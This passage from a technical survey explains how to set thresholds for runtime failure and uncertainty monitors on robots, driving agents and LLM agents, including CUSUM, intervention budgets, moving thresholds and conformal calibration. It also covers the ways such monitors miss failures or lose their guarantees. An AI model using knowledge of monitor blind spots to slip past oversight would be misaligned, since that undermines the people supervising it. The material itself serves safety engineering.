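Counting episodes instead of steps avoids this problem. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, takes the highest score from each healthy run of a language-model agent and sets the threshold at a percentile of these maximums. At the 95th percentile, about 5% of healthy runs should cause a false alarm, regardless of how the steps within a run depend on one another. This assumes that future runs are similar to the recorded ones and are not longer. Each run gives only one maximum, so 20 recordings are barely enough to estimate a 95th percentile.

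Greenberg and Mannor extend the idea to longer periods, testing whether a trained agent's rewards have begun to fall. They join randomly chosen whole episodes into long sequences, which preserves the correlations within each episode, and set the threshold so that 5% of the sequences would cause a false alarm. On three simulated tasks, the false-alarm rate in new runs was close to the intended 5% per 30 or 50 episodes. They had 3,000 to 10,000 recorded episodes for each task, far more than most physical robots could supply.

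A percentile threshold also applies only to the system that produced the scores. Dubey calibrated a monitor on one language model and then used it on another with the same tasks and tools. The monitor raised false alarms in 75% of the second model's healthy runs.

### Smoothing, persistence and cumulative sums

A single high score may mean little. Estimated value can drop briefly when a robot touches or regrasps an object, and these drops are often harmless. *UniIntervene* (2026), a method for deciding when to interrupt a robot learning on real hardware, therefore adds up recent shortfalls in progress and intervenes when the total is high.

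The simplest remedy is smoothing, where an average of recent scores is compared with the threshold. Averaging 20 independent scores reduces the standard deviation by a factor of about 4.5, but the reduction is smaller when the scores are correlated.

A persistence rule raises a flag only after several high scores in a row. With a 1% false-alarm rate and independent steps, three false alarms in a row would occur in only about 0.05% of 500-step episodes. But a ten-step burst meets this requirement, so in the earlier example the rule would still interrupt 39% of ordinary episodes. Requiring three high scores also delays the flag by two steps. The truck, which decides once a second, would travel another 50 metres in that time at 25 metres per second.

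Small but lasting increases are easier to detect with a cumulative sum, often called CUSUM:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + z_t - \kappa)$$

Here $z_t$ is the score in standard deviations above its usual average, and $\kappa$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose $\kappa$ is 0.5 and the alarm threshold is 5. If the score rises to 1.5 and stays there, the sum grows by 1 per step and reaches the threshold on the fifth step. A 99th-percentile threshold on single steps would miss this rise, because it would be 2.33 for normally distributed scores. A single spike of 4 adds only 3.5 to the sum, which then shrinks as the score returns to normal.

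The sum takes time to grow, however. Dubey tested such a monitor on 1,882 recorded runs of other developers' agents. It ranked failed runs above healthy ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745, but at a 5% false-alarm budget it caught only 4.8% of failures, about as many as random flagging would. Of the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the first mistake. The monitor caught 51% of the failures that left at least nine steps after the first mistake.

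Correlated scores can also push the CUSUM sum up for many steps without any real change. Greenberg and Mannor point out that standard CUSUM methods assume independent samples. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) applied CUSUM to anomaly scores from reinforcement learning tasks and still found "quite large" false-alarm rates.

### Why most flags can be wrong

If danger is rare, most warnings from even a fairly accurate flag will be false alarms. Suppose 1% of steps are dangerous, and the flag catches 90% of them but also goes off on 5% of safe steps. In 10,000 steps, it gives 90 correct warnings and 495 false alarms, so about 15% of warnings are correct. If 0.1% of steps are dangerous, the share falls to 1.8%.

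Reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags more than catching the remaining hazards does. In the first example, 48% of flags would be correct with a 1% false-alarm rate. Catching every dangerous step while keeping the 5% rate would raise the share to only 17%.

### Weighing the cost of failure against the cost of intervening

A flag that is right 15% of the time may still be worth acting on. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent fails if it continues, $L$ the cost of a failure, $c$ the cost of intervening and $q$ the probability that the fallback fails. Continuing has an expected cost of $pL$, and intervening has an expected cost of $c + qL$. Intervening is cheaper when

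$$p > q + \frac{c}{L}$$

If a failure costs 1,000, an intervention costs 5 and the fallback fails 0.2% of the time, the threshold is 0.2% + 5/1,000 = 0.7%. At a 1% chance of failure, continuing costs 10 on average and intervening costs 7. At 0.5%, continuing costs 5, so the agent should continue. If every dangerous step in the first base-rate example would lead to failure, continuing after a flag would cost about 150 on average, so intervening would be worthwhile even though 85% of the flags are wrong.

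The threshold depends heavily on the fallback. If braking hard on a busy highway causes a crash 3% of the time, the threshold rises to 3.5%. The rule also assumes that each decision is final, but an agent might do better to wait a second for more information if it can do so safely.

The cost rule needs a probability, but most uncertainty scores provide at best a ranking. The highest-ranked action could have a 0.1% or a 10% chance of failure, and the rule would flag it at 10% but not at 0.1%.

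A designer can convert a score $u$ into a probability by fitting a logistic curve to past outcomes:

$$P(\text{failure}\mid u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(wu+b)}}, \qquad u^* = \frac{1}{w}\left(\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} - b\right)$$

The second formula gives the score $u^*$ at which the chance of failure equals the chosen threshold $p^*$. *ExpSeek* (2026) uses a similar curve to decide when a web-browsing agent should receive guidance. The curve relates the entropy of each step, a measure of how unsure the language model is about its output, to the probability that the step is correct. The cut-off is the entropy at which this probability is 50%. *ExpSeek* also refits the curve on resampled data to get a range of cut-offs, and intervenes with some probability when a step's entropy falls within that range.

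A 50% cut-off would be far too high for the truck. With invented values of $w = 4$ and $b = -8$, the chance of failure is 0.7% at a score of 0.76 and reaches 50% only at a score of 2.0. If the fallback never fails, a 50% cut-off makes sense only when an intervention costs half as much as a failure.

Low probabilities are also hard to check. It takes 427 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate at a given score is below 0.7%. With less data, the threshold depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve relating score to failure rate.

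### Setting a budget for interventions

If a person has to respond to each flag, the designer may know how many interruptions that person can handle but not what a failure costs. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, set thresholds from such a budget. Their robot learns by copying a human supervisor, who takes over when it asks for help. It asks if either of two scores is too high:

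- Novelty is the variance among the actions that five copies of the policy propose, each trained on a different sample of the demonstrations.
- Risk is 1 minus the estimated, slightly discounted probability that the robot will complete the task.

If the budget is 1%, each threshold is the 99th percentile of its score over the states the robot has visited. The method recalculates both thresholds after every episode. Hoque and colleagues note that the risk estimate has to separate risky states from others but need not be precise, so a score too imprecise for the cost rule can still work with a budget.

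In a test of the method, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. Novelty triggered requests at a rate of 1.15% and risk at 0.79%. Both rates are close to the 1% budget, but two separate 1% thresholds can together produce a request rate of up to 2%.

The budget also limits only the number of requests. After a request, the supervisor stays in control until the robot's proposed action is close to their own and the estimated risk is below its median. The next table compares ThriftyDAgger with three earlier methods over 10,000 training steps. In HG-DAgger, the human decides when to step in. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger request help when they predict that the robot's action will differ too much from the human's.

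| Method | Interventions | Steps under human control | Success without help after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 60 | 2,555 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 87 | 936 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger handed control to the human only 84 times, but the human controlled the robot for 42% of the training steps. The robot therefore learned from more than twice as many new human actions as with any earlier method, which may explain part of its higher success rate. Setting a threshold by hand is difficult. For example, SafeDAgger's recommended cut-off of 0.008 marked about 20% of states as unsafe.

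In a study where ten people each supervised three simulated robots, ThriftyDAgger required fewer human actions than the other methods. The robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 for the next best methods.

A fixed budget does not adjust to the amount of danger. If the robot improves and all its scores fall, the percentile threshold falls too, so the robot still asks for help about 1% of the time. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, criticise both fixed uncertainty thresholds and fixed intervention rates for this reason. They train a score to be high where the robot's action differs from the human's and low where they agree, so the robot asks for help less often as it learns. They report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in human effort and learning efficiency.

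The best number of interventions also depends on the helper. *ASK in the Dark* (2026) varied the uncertainty threshold at which an agent consults a small language model. Lowering the threshold led to more consultations in every environment. It raised the average reward in a number-guessing game but reduced it in two navigation tasks, where the language model planned poorly.

### Thresholds that follow recent scores

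Uncertainty usually falls during training, so a fixed threshold chosen early in training may never be exceeded later. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* therefore uses a moving threshold while a simulated car learns to cross intersections without traffic lights. The car keeps separate lists of its recent epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty scores, and asks an expert for advice if either current score exceeds a set percentile of the corresponding list. The expert is the simulator's rule-based driver, which has access to every vehicle's state.

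Advice was available for half of the training steps, except in the last row of the table.

| Training method | Success in 75% traffic | Success in full traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| Advice for one step at a time | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| Advice for five steps, then none for five | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| The same, available for 75% of training | 64.2% | 47.1% |

The moving thresholds brought no clear gain with one-step advice. The improvement came from following the expert for five steps, long enough for the car to experience more of a manoeuvre. Too much advice made the car perform worse than no advice. The gains are uncertain because each method had only three training runs, with standard deviations of about 3 to 7 percentage points. The experiments also did not compare the moving thresholds with a fixed one.

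The study tested a fixed threshold after training. The car braked to a stop whenever its aleatoric score exceeded the 90th percentile of scores from a validation set. In 75% traffic, this raised the success rate from 73.5% to 76%, a gain of less than one standard deviation.

A threshold can also depend on how much risk an episode has already used up. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, gives each episode a total safety budget $B$ and limits the cost of the action at step $t$ to

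$$\tau_t = \frac{B - C_t}{T - t}\; g(d_t, \Delta_t)$$

where $C_t$ is the cost so far and $T$ is the length of the episode. The factor $g$ is at most 1 and shrinks in dense traffic (high $d_t$) or when density changes suddenly (high $\Delta_t$). If the proposed action exceeds the limit, the system picks the available action with the lowest predicted risk.

Suppose the budget is 10 for 100 steps and $g$ is 1. The first limit is 0.1. If the agent has used 8 after 50 steps, the limit falls to 2 / 50 = 0.04. If it has used only 1 after 90 steps, the limit rises to 9 / 10 = 0.9, nine times the first limit, so a careful agent may take an action near the end that was not allowed at the start. The total stays within the budget, but a single action can use most of it.

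The safety system reduced the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069 across four simulated driving tasks, with traffic that ranged from stable to highly changeable. The driving policy was the same with and without the system, so the system caused the drop. Tomashevskiy did not compare it with a fixed threshold, so the benefit of adapting the threshold is unknown. The cost signal is a hand-designed measure of closeness to other vehicles or the road edge and includes no learned uncertainty. The published data also seem to contain errors, because the standard deviations for collision rate, proximity risk and minimum distance are identical in the merging task.

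### How a moving threshold comes to accept danger

A threshold based on recent scores rises as they rise, so it can miss a gradual increase. Suppose the threshold is the 95th percentile of the last 1,000 scores, and the average score rises by a tenth of a standard deviation every 1,000 steps. After 50,000 steps, the average is five standard deviations higher. A threshold fixed at the start would now flag almost every step, but the moving one flags about 5.5%, up from 5%.

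After a sudden change, the moving threshold flags fewer steps as its window fills with the new scores, even if the danger remains. If scores jump by five standard deviations, it flags every step until the new scores make up 5% of the 1,000-step window, which takes 50 steps. After 100 steps it flags about half of new steps, and after 1,000 it is back to flagging 5%.

Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, measured a similar effect in a failure monitor for simulated robot arms. After an episode whose highest score was $M$, they adjust the threshold by

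$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + 0.05\,\big(\mathbf{1}[M > \tau] - 0.1\big)$$

An alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and an episode without one lowers it by 0.005, so the threshold settles where about one episode in ten causes an alarm. If every episode updates the threshold, correct alarms raise it as well as false ones. When a third of episodes fail and only 10% of episodes can cause an alarm, the monitor can catch at most 30% of failures.

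When Jadhav and colleagues updated the threshold after every episode in one set of tasks, the monitor raised false alarms in 0.5% of successful episodes but flagged only 29.4% of failures. When they updated the threshold only after successful episodes, the monitor flagged 94.1% of failures, with a false-alarm rate of 8.2%.

That solution requires knowing how each episode would have ended, which can't be observed if an alarm stops the robot. It also worked less well when lighting and objects changed together, with false-alarm rates of 19% to 37%. Changing the threshold can't help if the score no longer ranks failures correctly. In recordings of real robot arms, a fixed monitor's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.54 after the robots switched to a new task or a new version of their policy.

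Basing the threshold on known conditions instead of recent scores may be safer. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a cumulative sum with a separate threshold for each driving mode. These thresholds detected changes sooner than a single global threshold, with no more false alarms. If the designer fixes each mode's threshold in advance, scores that rise slowly within a mode will eventually cross it.

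## Conformal calibration of thresholds

A percentile from recorded runs is only an estimate, so new runs may produce more false alarms than the designer intended. Conformal prediction adjusts the percentile slightly to give the false-alarm rate a proven upper limit. This limit holds for any score, however poor, and any distribution of scores, as long as new runs come from the same conditions as the recorded ones.

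### A threshold from ranks

The designer first records $N$ successful runs that played no part in training. These are the calibration set. Each run gets a single score, such as its highest uncertainty at any step. The designer then chooses $\alpha$, the acceptable share of successful runs with a false alarm, sorts the $N$ scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position $k$ as the threshold:

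$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and an $\alpha$ of 0.05, $k$ is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

The proof relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the scores is equally likely. Independent runs of one policy under the same conditions are exchangeable. If a new successful run joins the $N$ recorded ones, its score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $N+1$. It causes a false alarm only if it lies above the threshold, which requires a rank of at least $k+1$. Hence

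$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \frac{N+1-k}{N+1} \le \alpha$$

In the example, ranks 96 to 100 cause an alarm, which is five of 100 equally likely ranks.

A finite threshold requires at least 19 runs for a 5% limit and at least 99 for a 1% limit. With 19 runs and a 5% limit, $k$ is 19, so the threshold is the highest recorded score. With 18 runs, the formula gives 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there is no 19th score.

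The correction from $N$ to $N+1$ matters most in small calibration sets. The ordinary 95th percentile of 20 scores is the 19th smallest, and a new run's score exceeds it with probability 2/21, or 9.5%, rather than 5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) uses the uncorrected percentile for a robot failure detector and describes its error level as approximate for that reason.

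The 5% limit is also an average over the calibration sets the designer might have recorded. An unlucky set gives a threshold that is too low. With 19 runs, there is a 13.5% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 10%, and with 99 runs the chance is 2.5%. The limit is an average over driving conditions too. If one run in ten takes place in rain, a flag that goes off in half of the rainy runs and none of the dry ones still meets the limit.

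### Why the unit is a run

Steps within a run are not exchangeable with steps from other runs, because neighbouring steps tend to have similar scores. In an extreme case, suppose all 100 steps of a run have the same score and the designer pools the steps of ten runs. The 1,000 pooled scores then contain only ten independent values. For a 5% limit, the formula picks the 951st smallest of the 1,000 scores, which is the score of the highest run. A new run exceeds all ten with a probability of 1/11, so 9.1% of new steps cause a false alarm instead of 5%.

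A long run has many chances for a false alarm, even if the limit is valid at each step. The designer therefore has to reduce each run to one number before ranking the runs, commonly in one of three ways.

Taking the maximum step score as the run's score, as in Dubey's monitor, lets at least 95% of successful runs pass without any alarm. However, one odd step then determines the whole run's score, which can push the threshold up.

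**Quantile within the run.** The designer takes, say, the 90th percentile of the step scores in each run and then ranks these percentiles across runs. If a run has 90 steps with a score of 1 and ten with a score of 4, its maximum is 4 but its 90th percentile is 1. The resulting threshold is lower than one based on maximums, so it catches weaker signals, but it also gives a weaker guarantee. With 95% probability, at most 10% of the steps in a new successful run exceed the threshold. A run of 100 steps could therefore contain ten false alarms, which may be acceptable if a flag only slows the agent down.

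**Time-varying band.** Scores often follow a pattern, such as rising when a robot grips an object. The designer can use some of the calibration runs to calculate the average score $\mu(t)$ at each step $t$. Each remaining run $i$, with scores $\eta_i(t)$, then gets its largest deviation from that average as its single number:

$$R_i = \max_t \left|\frac{\eta_i(t)-\mu(t)}{s(t)}\right|, \qquad \tau_t = \mu(t) + q\,s(t)$$

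Here $s(t)$ sets the relative width of the band over time, and $q$ is the value of $R_i$ at the conformal position. If the average score is 1 at the start and 5 during the grip, and the band is 1 wide throughout, the threshold is 2 at the start and 6 during the grip. A score of 4 at the start exceeds this threshold but would be missed with a constant threshold of 6.

Calculating a separate 95th percentile at every step limits false alarms at each step but not over a run.

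### Calibrating on successes

FIPER, a failure detector by Römer and colleagues, uses all of these thresholds except the quantile within a run. It monitors robot policies that learned from demonstrations and combines two scores. One measures how novel the camera images are, using random network distillation on the policy's internal representation of them. The other measures how uncertain the policy is about its next movements. These policies generate movements by random sampling, so FIPER draws a batch of movements, divides the space of gripper positions into cells and calculates the entropy of the samples over the cells.

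Entropy is a better measure than variance here. If half of the samples pass an obstacle through one cell on the left and half through one cell on the right, the variance is large but the entropy is only 1 bit. Samples spread evenly over eight cells have an entropy of 3 bits, even if the cells are close together.

FIPER sums each of its two scores over recent steps and raises a flag only if both sums exceed their thresholds. Two alarms cannot coincide more often than either occurs, so the combined flag's false-alarm rate stays within the limit $\alpha$. If either score could trigger the flag, the rate could be as high as $2\alpha$.

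Römer and colleagues tested these choices on three simulated and two real tasks. The table averages their results over the tasks and ten values of $\alpha$ from 1% to 10%. For correctly flagged failures, the last column gives the average time of the first flag as a share of the maximum run length.

| Flag requires | Threshold | Failures flagged | Successes without an alarm | First flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
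| Both scores | Maximum per run | 59% | 87% | 45% |
| Both scores | Time-varying band | 72% | 84% | 47% |
| Both scores | Separate percentile at each step | 91% | 65% | 30% |
| Either score | Maximum per run | 93% | 43% | 20% |
| Either score | Time-varying band | 98% | 18% | 8% |
| Either score | Separate percentile at each step | 100% | 5% | 2% |

Römer and colleagues prefer the version that uses both scores with a separate percentile at each step, although it has no guarantee for the run as a whole. It catches far more failures than the guaranteed versions and catches them earlier, but it raises false alarms in about a third of successful runs.

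Even with the guaranteed thresholds, 13% to 16% of successful runs had a false alarm, although $\alpha$ was never above 10%. This is probably because many test runs, including every run of the two real tasks, used deliberately altered conditions that the guarantee does not cover. The real tasks also had only ten calibration runs each, too few to support a limit below 1/11, or 9.1%, and nine of the ten values of $\alpha$ were lower than that. The same runs were also used to train and calibrate the novelty score. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that the proof requires separate runs, but report that sharing them worked well.

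FAIL-Detect, an earlier detector by Xu and colleagues, scores how improbable the policy's current observation is and does not use the proposed actions. In the same tests, its score reached a balanced accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.78 for FIPER. FAIL-Detect also judges each step separately. When Römer and colleagues did this with a separate percentile threshold at each step, most successful runs had a false alarm. Adding up scores over recent steps greatly reduced the number of successful runs with false alarms.

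None of these guarantees limits the number of missed failures. If the scores were random numbers, the procedure would still keep false alarms below 5%, but the flag would catch only about 5% of failures.

### Calibrating on failures

A designer who has recordings of failures can apply the same ranking to them and limit missed failures instead. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) does this with a robot arm that tilts an opaque bottle. The bottle may be empty or full of rice, and the arm must not spill any. Before each short sequence of movements, a world model predicts the result and a classifier estimates the probability of a spill. The arm proceeds if the highest estimate is below a threshold $\epsilon$ and stops otherwise.

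Kim and colleagues let the arm spill rice 50 times and recorded the estimate for each sequence that caused a spill. They wanted to miss at most 12% of such sequences, so the conformal formula sets $\epsilon$ to the sixth-lowest of the 50 estimates. The probability that a new spill has an estimate below $\epsilon$ is at most 6/51, or 11.8%.

One world model used only a camera, and another also had a touch sensor on the gripper, which can detect whether the bottle is full. Before calibration, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the sequences that caused a spill. Calibration therefore lowered its threshold to 0.02, compared with 0.24 for the model with the touch sensor.

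| World model | Threshold | Full bottle: rice spilled | Empty bottle: arm stopped needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 0.02 | 14% | 82% |
| Camera and touch | 0.24 | 14% | 40% |

Each percentage comes from 50 runs. Both spill rates are close to the target, since 14% of 50 runs is compatible with a true rate between 6% and 27%. The camera model reaches its rate by stopping almost every time, whether or not there is any rice. Calibration cannot supply the missing information about the bottle, so it limits spills by causing false alarms.

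The guarantee also required 50 real failures. Collecting that many is practical in a task with rice but not with a truck, unless the designer trusts a simulator to produce realistic crashes.

With recordings of both successes and failures, the designer can calculate a threshold from each. For a score that rises with danger, the final threshold must be at least as high as the success-based one to limit false alarms, and no higher than the failure-based one to limit misses. If the success-based threshold is higher, the procedure cannot guarantee both limits, and the designer must find a better score or relax one of the limits.

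### A claimed guarantee of detection

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, claim to guarantee a detection rate without using any examples of out-of-distribution transitions. They train five autoencoders on transitions from the training environment to reconstruct the next state, given the current one. They then pool the reconstruction errors from further steps in that environment and set the threshold at their $\delta$-quantile. The detector flags a transition if all five of its errors reach the threshold.

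With a $\delta$ of 0.05, the threshold is the 5th percentile of familiar errors, so a single autoencoder would flag about 95% of familiar transitions. An unfamiliar transition's error is meant to exceed the threshold at least 95% of the time, but this follows only if unfamiliar transitions tend to have errors at least as large as familiar ones, which exchangeability does not imply. Requiring all five errors to reach the threshold reduces false alarms but weakens the detection claim. If each autoencoder detects 95% of unfamiliar transitions, all five together are guaranteed to flag only 75%. The calibration also pools individual steps instead of whole runs.

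The detector does well at ranking. Prashant and colleagues tested it in four simulated environments, each with 1,000 unaltered episodes, 500 with random disturbances to the actions and 500 with altered physics. Its overall AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.88 and was 0.01 to 0.08 higher than that of the best competing method in every environment. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so these results do not test the guarantee.

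### Better scores and common scales

Conformal calibration controls the false-alarm rate of any score, but how many failures the flag catches depends on the score. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) improve the score by training a network $f$ to predict, at every step, the probability that a robot will complete its task. Here "calibration" means that the predicted probabilities match the outcomes, so about 80% of runs with a prediction of 80% should succeed.

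The usual approach labels every step of a run with its final outcome $y$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues instead train each prediction towards the next one, and only the last prediction towards the outcome:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(f(h_t)-f(h_{t+1})\big)^2 + \big(f(h_T)-y\big)^2$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$. An older copy of the network supplies the prediction for the next step, as in Q-learning. If half of the runs that reach a certain point go on to fail, each outcome there is either 0 or 1, while the next prediction is already close to 0.5 and so a less noisy target. They proved that the best predictor is the policy's value function, which here equals the probability of success.

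The Brier score measures the quality of the predictions. It is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, so lower is better. The table compares the two ways of training the same network design, evaluated on tasks that were not in its training data. The policies are robot models that take images and written instructions as input.

| Policy and setting | Brier, outcome labels | Brier, next-step targets | AUROC, outcome labels | AUROC, next-step targets |
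|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| OpenVLA, real arm | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| UniVLA, simulation | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| π0-FAST, simulation | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| π0, simulation | 0.172 | 0.097 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

The new targets improved the Brier score in five of six settings but the AUROC in only three. Better probabilities help with the cost rule, but a conformal flag depends only on their ranking, so halving every probability would not change its alarms. A network that always predicted the average success rate would be perfectly calibrated but useless as a flag, because it would give every state-action pair the same score.

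Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use $1-f$ as the danger score and calculate a time-varying band from successful runs to decide when to stop a run early. The band limits how often the robot abandons a run that would have succeeded, but not how many failing runs continue.

Conformal calibration can also put scores from different tasks on a common scale. *UNIQ* applies it to an offline agent with an ensemble of value networks. On held-out transitions, it measures how much a state's value differs from the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It then divides the ensemble's spread by a high quantile $\hat q$ of these errors. A spread of 0.5 becomes 0.25 if $\hat q$ is 2, and 2.5 if $\hat q$ is 0.2. When the result is above 1, the agent learns more cautious values for that state.

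This division uses the conformal quantile but does not keep its guarantee. The quantile limits errors on held-out transitions, while the score measures the spread of the networks' predictions, and there is no proof that a low score means a small error in a given state. The quantile is also valid only for the networks as they were when it was calculated, so the method recalculates it periodically as they change.

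The agent's average return over nine simulated tasks was 85.2, compared with 81.6 for the method it builds on. On one hopping task, leaving out the division reduced the return from 59.3 to 16.1 in a single training run. But the main results give an average of 101.6 for the same task over three runs, which should include the one that scored 59.3. The other two would then need to average about 123, more than any method scored on any task, so 59.3 and 101.6 were probably calculated in different ways.

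### When the guarantee stops holding

When the policy changes, its new runs are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, so the designer has to record a new calibration set. An agent that keeps learning while it acts would need a new set after every update, which is rarely practical.

A change in the environment has the same effect. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested failure detectors on a robot policy, using both familiar tasks and tasks the detectors had not seen. On the unseen tasks, balanced accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.55 for FAIL-Detect's score, from 0.76 to 0.64 for a nearest-neighbour score, and from 0.67 to 0.51, about as good as guessing, for the Mahalanobis distance. An uncertainty flag is meant to catch such shifts, so a high alarm rate there is not always a fault, but the designer can no longer say how many of the alarms are false.

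Responding to an alarm can also break the guarantee. Calibration runs usually come from an agent that acts without interruption. A monitored run is no different until its first alarm, so the limit on the chance of any false alarm still holds. After that alarm, the fallback may lead to states that no calibration run contains, so the limit does not cover later alarms if the agent resumes control.

Recalibration can make this worse. If every alarm ends the run, the new calibration set contains only runs that stayed below the old threshold. Setting a new threshold that stops 5% of those runs lowers it, so it stops 9.75% of all the runs that would have succeeded. After ten such rounds, it stops 43%. The designer can avoid this by leaving the flag inactive in a random sample of runs, if that is safe.

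### Adaptive conformal inference

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference in 2021 for data that are not exchangeable. Instead of fixing the error level in advance, it adjusts the level after every prediction. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, give the update as

$$\alpha_{k+1} = \alpha_k + \gamma(\alpha - e_k)$$

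Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\gamma$ is a step size (not the discount factor), and $e_k$ is 1 if the true outcome fell outside the predicted interval and 0 if it didn't. The width of the next interval is the $1-\alpha_{k+1}$ quantile of past errors. With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers $\alpha_k$ by 0.045 and widens the interval, while a correct prediction raises it by 0.005 and lets the interval shrink.

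Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives the average error rate:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} e_k = \alpha + \frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

The level $\alpha_k$ cannot drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. If it falls to 0, the interval includes every possible outcome, so the next prediction cannot miss and the level rises. If it reaches 1, the interval is empty, so the next prediction must miss and the level falls. The last term therefore shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. In the example, the error rate over 1,000 steps must lie between 8.2% and 10.3%, however the environment changes.

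This guarantee is much weaker than it may appear, because the average can hide a long series of misses after a sudden change. Intervals that include everything 90% of the time and nothing the rest of the time would meet the target but be useless. The method also widens its intervals only after a miss, so it suits small, frequent errors better than rare disasters.

To turn these intervals into a safety check, Wu and colleagues use a margin $h$ that is negative when the system breaks a safety limit. A learned model predicts the margin $\hat h$ that would follow an action. The controller may take the action only if

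$$\hat h \ge \hat Q$$

where $\hat Q$ is the current quantile of past prediction errors. Suppose a truck must stay 5 metres from the next car and the model predicts a gap of 9 metres, a margin of 4. If $\hat Q$ is 3 metres, the truck may proceed, and if it is 6, it may not. An allowed action can break the limit only if the prediction error exceeds $\hat Q$, which counts as a miss. In the long run, the share of steps that break the limit is therefore at most $\alpha$. The proof assumes that some action always passes the check, like the emergency stop in MASE.

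### Counting severity as well as frequency

The standard update treats a gap that is 10 centimetres too short the same as a collision. Wu and colleagues make the correction depend on severity. They replace $e_k$ with

$$L_k = e_k\,(1+\beta c_k)$$

where $c_k$ is the cost of the violation, from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how much severity counts. If $\beta$ is 4, a harmless miss still lowers the level by 0.045, but one that leads to a violation with a cost of 0.5 lowers it by 0.05 × (3 − 0.1) = 0.145. The long-run average of $L_k$ equals $\alpha$ by the same argument as before. Since $L_k$ is at least $\beta c_k$, the average cost is at most $\alpha/\beta$, or 0.025 in this example. The limit on the frequency of violations still applies.

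Wu and colleagues compared both versions on four simulated control problems whose goals rewarded leaving the safe region. In one problem, after the system's dynamics changed, the standard version broke the limit ten times while the cost-aware version broke it once over the same period. The table gives results for MountainCar, where a weak car must drive up a hill. The last column measures performance on the task, and lower is better in every column.

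| Method | Target $\alpha$ | Steps in violation | Average violation cost | Task cost (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1 | 5.98% | 0.00376 | −2.06 |
| Cost-aware | 0.1 | 1.53% | 0.00079 | −1.91 |
| Standard | 0.01 | 0.89% | 0.00023 | −1.94 |
| Cost-aware | 0.01 | 0.30% | 0.00007 | −1.88 |

At the same target, the cost-aware version is much safer and slightly worse at the task. But the standard version with a target of 0.01 beats the cost-aware version with a target of 0.1 in all three columns, so on this problem a designer could have gained as much by choosing a stricter target for the standard version. The cost-aware version still has a proven limit on average harm, which the designer can set separately from the limit on frequency.

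## What the agent does when a flag is raised

After a flag, the agent can choose another action, hand control to a fallback policy or ask for help. It can also learn to steer away before it reaches the unfamiliar region. Each response has its own requirements:

| Response | What the agent needs |
|---|---|
| Choose another action | A score for every available action before it takes any of them |
| Hand over to a fallback policy | A warning while the fallback can still reach safety |
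| Steer away in advance | A prediction of which actions lead to unfamiliar situations later |
| Ask for help | Time to wait for an answer, and a helper who knows better |

### Choosing another action

The truck first limits its choice to actions whose uncertainty is below the threshold. This response interrupts the task least because the learned policy stays in control.

Blocking flagged actions works best when only some of the actions are unfamiliar. If the whole state is unfamiliar, every action needs to be flagged, because the agent will choose from any that pass by mistake. Suppose each of ten actions has a 5% chance of a wrongly low uncertainty score. If these errors are independent, the chance that at least one action passes is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Scores in the same state usually rise and fall together, so the real figure should be lower, but having more actions still raises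 the chance that one passes by mistake.

### Handing over to a fallback

Rotman and colleagues compared three triggers for switching their video-streaming system from its learned policy, Pensieve, to a simple fallback rule, Buffer-Based.

- **Novelty.** A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the training data, here the averages and standard deviations of recent network speeds. The fallback takes over after three readings in a row outside the boundary.
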